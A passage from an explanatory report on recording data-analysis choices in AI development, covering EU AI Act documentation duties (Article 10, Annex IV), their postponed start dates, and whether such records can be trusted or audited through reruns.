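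There is much less evidence on whether documentation improves decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It finds that companies increasingly use documentation, guidelines and toolkits, but these are often poorly suited to particular products and ways of working. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what practitioners find difficult, but very little about whether having to write down their reasons changes their choices.

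### What European law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act will make some of this documentation compulsory for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AutoServe's model was American and sorted sales enquiries, but a model that assessed European borrowers for a lender would probably be covered.

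Article 10 of the Act covers training and test data. The amended text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires companies to have suitable practices for managing their data. These must cover design choices, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Companies must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify any gaps that prevent them from complying. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. A lender that had deleted all its borderline applicants would struggle to show that its remaining test data were representative.

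Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The items most relevant to an analyst's choices are:

- the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them
- the main classification choices and what the system is designed to optimise
- how the company obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data
- any pre-trained systems from other suppliers, and how the company used or modified them
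- the measures used in testing, why they are appropriate, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

This list would cover both the threshold of 500 and the deletion. But it does not expressly require a company to state which alternatives its team rejected, how many records a cleaning step removed, or how the removal changed the score. A company could write that it had "removed leads with ambiguous scores", and an auditor would learn little from this. *TechOps* (2025) offers more detailed templates for the Act's documentation, on the grounds that earlier ones do not capture technical practice across a system's whole life.

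None of these duties applies yet. Those for uses such as credit assessment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set these dates.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III because of its use, such as credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
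| Covered by the product laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

A company could therefore start selling a credit model to private lenders in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting these requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones.

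Public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to obtain documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work. The provision that allows this does not give independent researchers the same power, so they may still depend on what a company is willing to show them.

### Whether the records can be trusted

The most obvious objection to recording choices is the time it takes. One person Wang and Groth interviewed spent weeks every year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. Short notes written when each choice is made should take less effort than reconstructing the choices later. If a project involves 40 choices worth recording and each takes 15 minutes to record, the total is ten hours. A team could save more time by recording only choices that remove cases, change the target or noticeably affect the score, but it would have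 to judge which choices those are.

Records can also become a formality. Some interviewees described compliance as a one-time hurdle. After the lawyers had signed off a design, people felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next big review. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, though writing that into law would be harder than recommending it. Somebody outside the team could test the records by picking a few at random and trying to reproduce the numbers in them. If the numbers can't be reproduced, the records are probably just a formality.

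A more serious objection is that people can write records to justify a choice they have already made. Max could truthfully have written that nobody knew which side of 500 the deleted leads were on, and left out that every other option had scored worse. Logging each attempt as it happens, with its date and score, makes this harder, and AI agents can already keep such logs automatically. But people can still try things outside the log, and they may hesitate to be frank in it because a note that calls a solution imperfect could later turn up in a lawsuit.

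Rerunning the analysis is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about their reasons. An auditor can try the other defensible options, as in a multiverse analysis. If the result barely changes, the team's reason for its choice hardly matters. If the result changes a lot, the company has to defend the choice, however sincere the original reason was. The auditor needs the original data, but European data-protection rules limit how long companies may keep personal data, so a company may have to erase the deleted leads before anyone asks to see them. It could still keep the counts and the scores from each alternative, which is a reason to run the alternatives early.

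Logs and reruns don't help with a choice that nobody noticed. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They argue that people's professions and institutions shape which problems they recognise, and that choices of proxy and ground truth often pass as purely technical.

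Some systems treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator might record how many suspicious advertisements a feature finds and think nothing else needs explaining. Somebody who supports sex workers would be more likely to ask who else the system will flag and what the police will do with the list.

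This is a reason to let people from other professions read the records while the team can still change its mind. A form with fixed questions can also help, though it can only cover choices that somebody has already noticed. If the students in the machine-learning class had had to fill in a line headed "similarity measure", they would have had to write "straight-line distance", and some might have wondered why they were using it.
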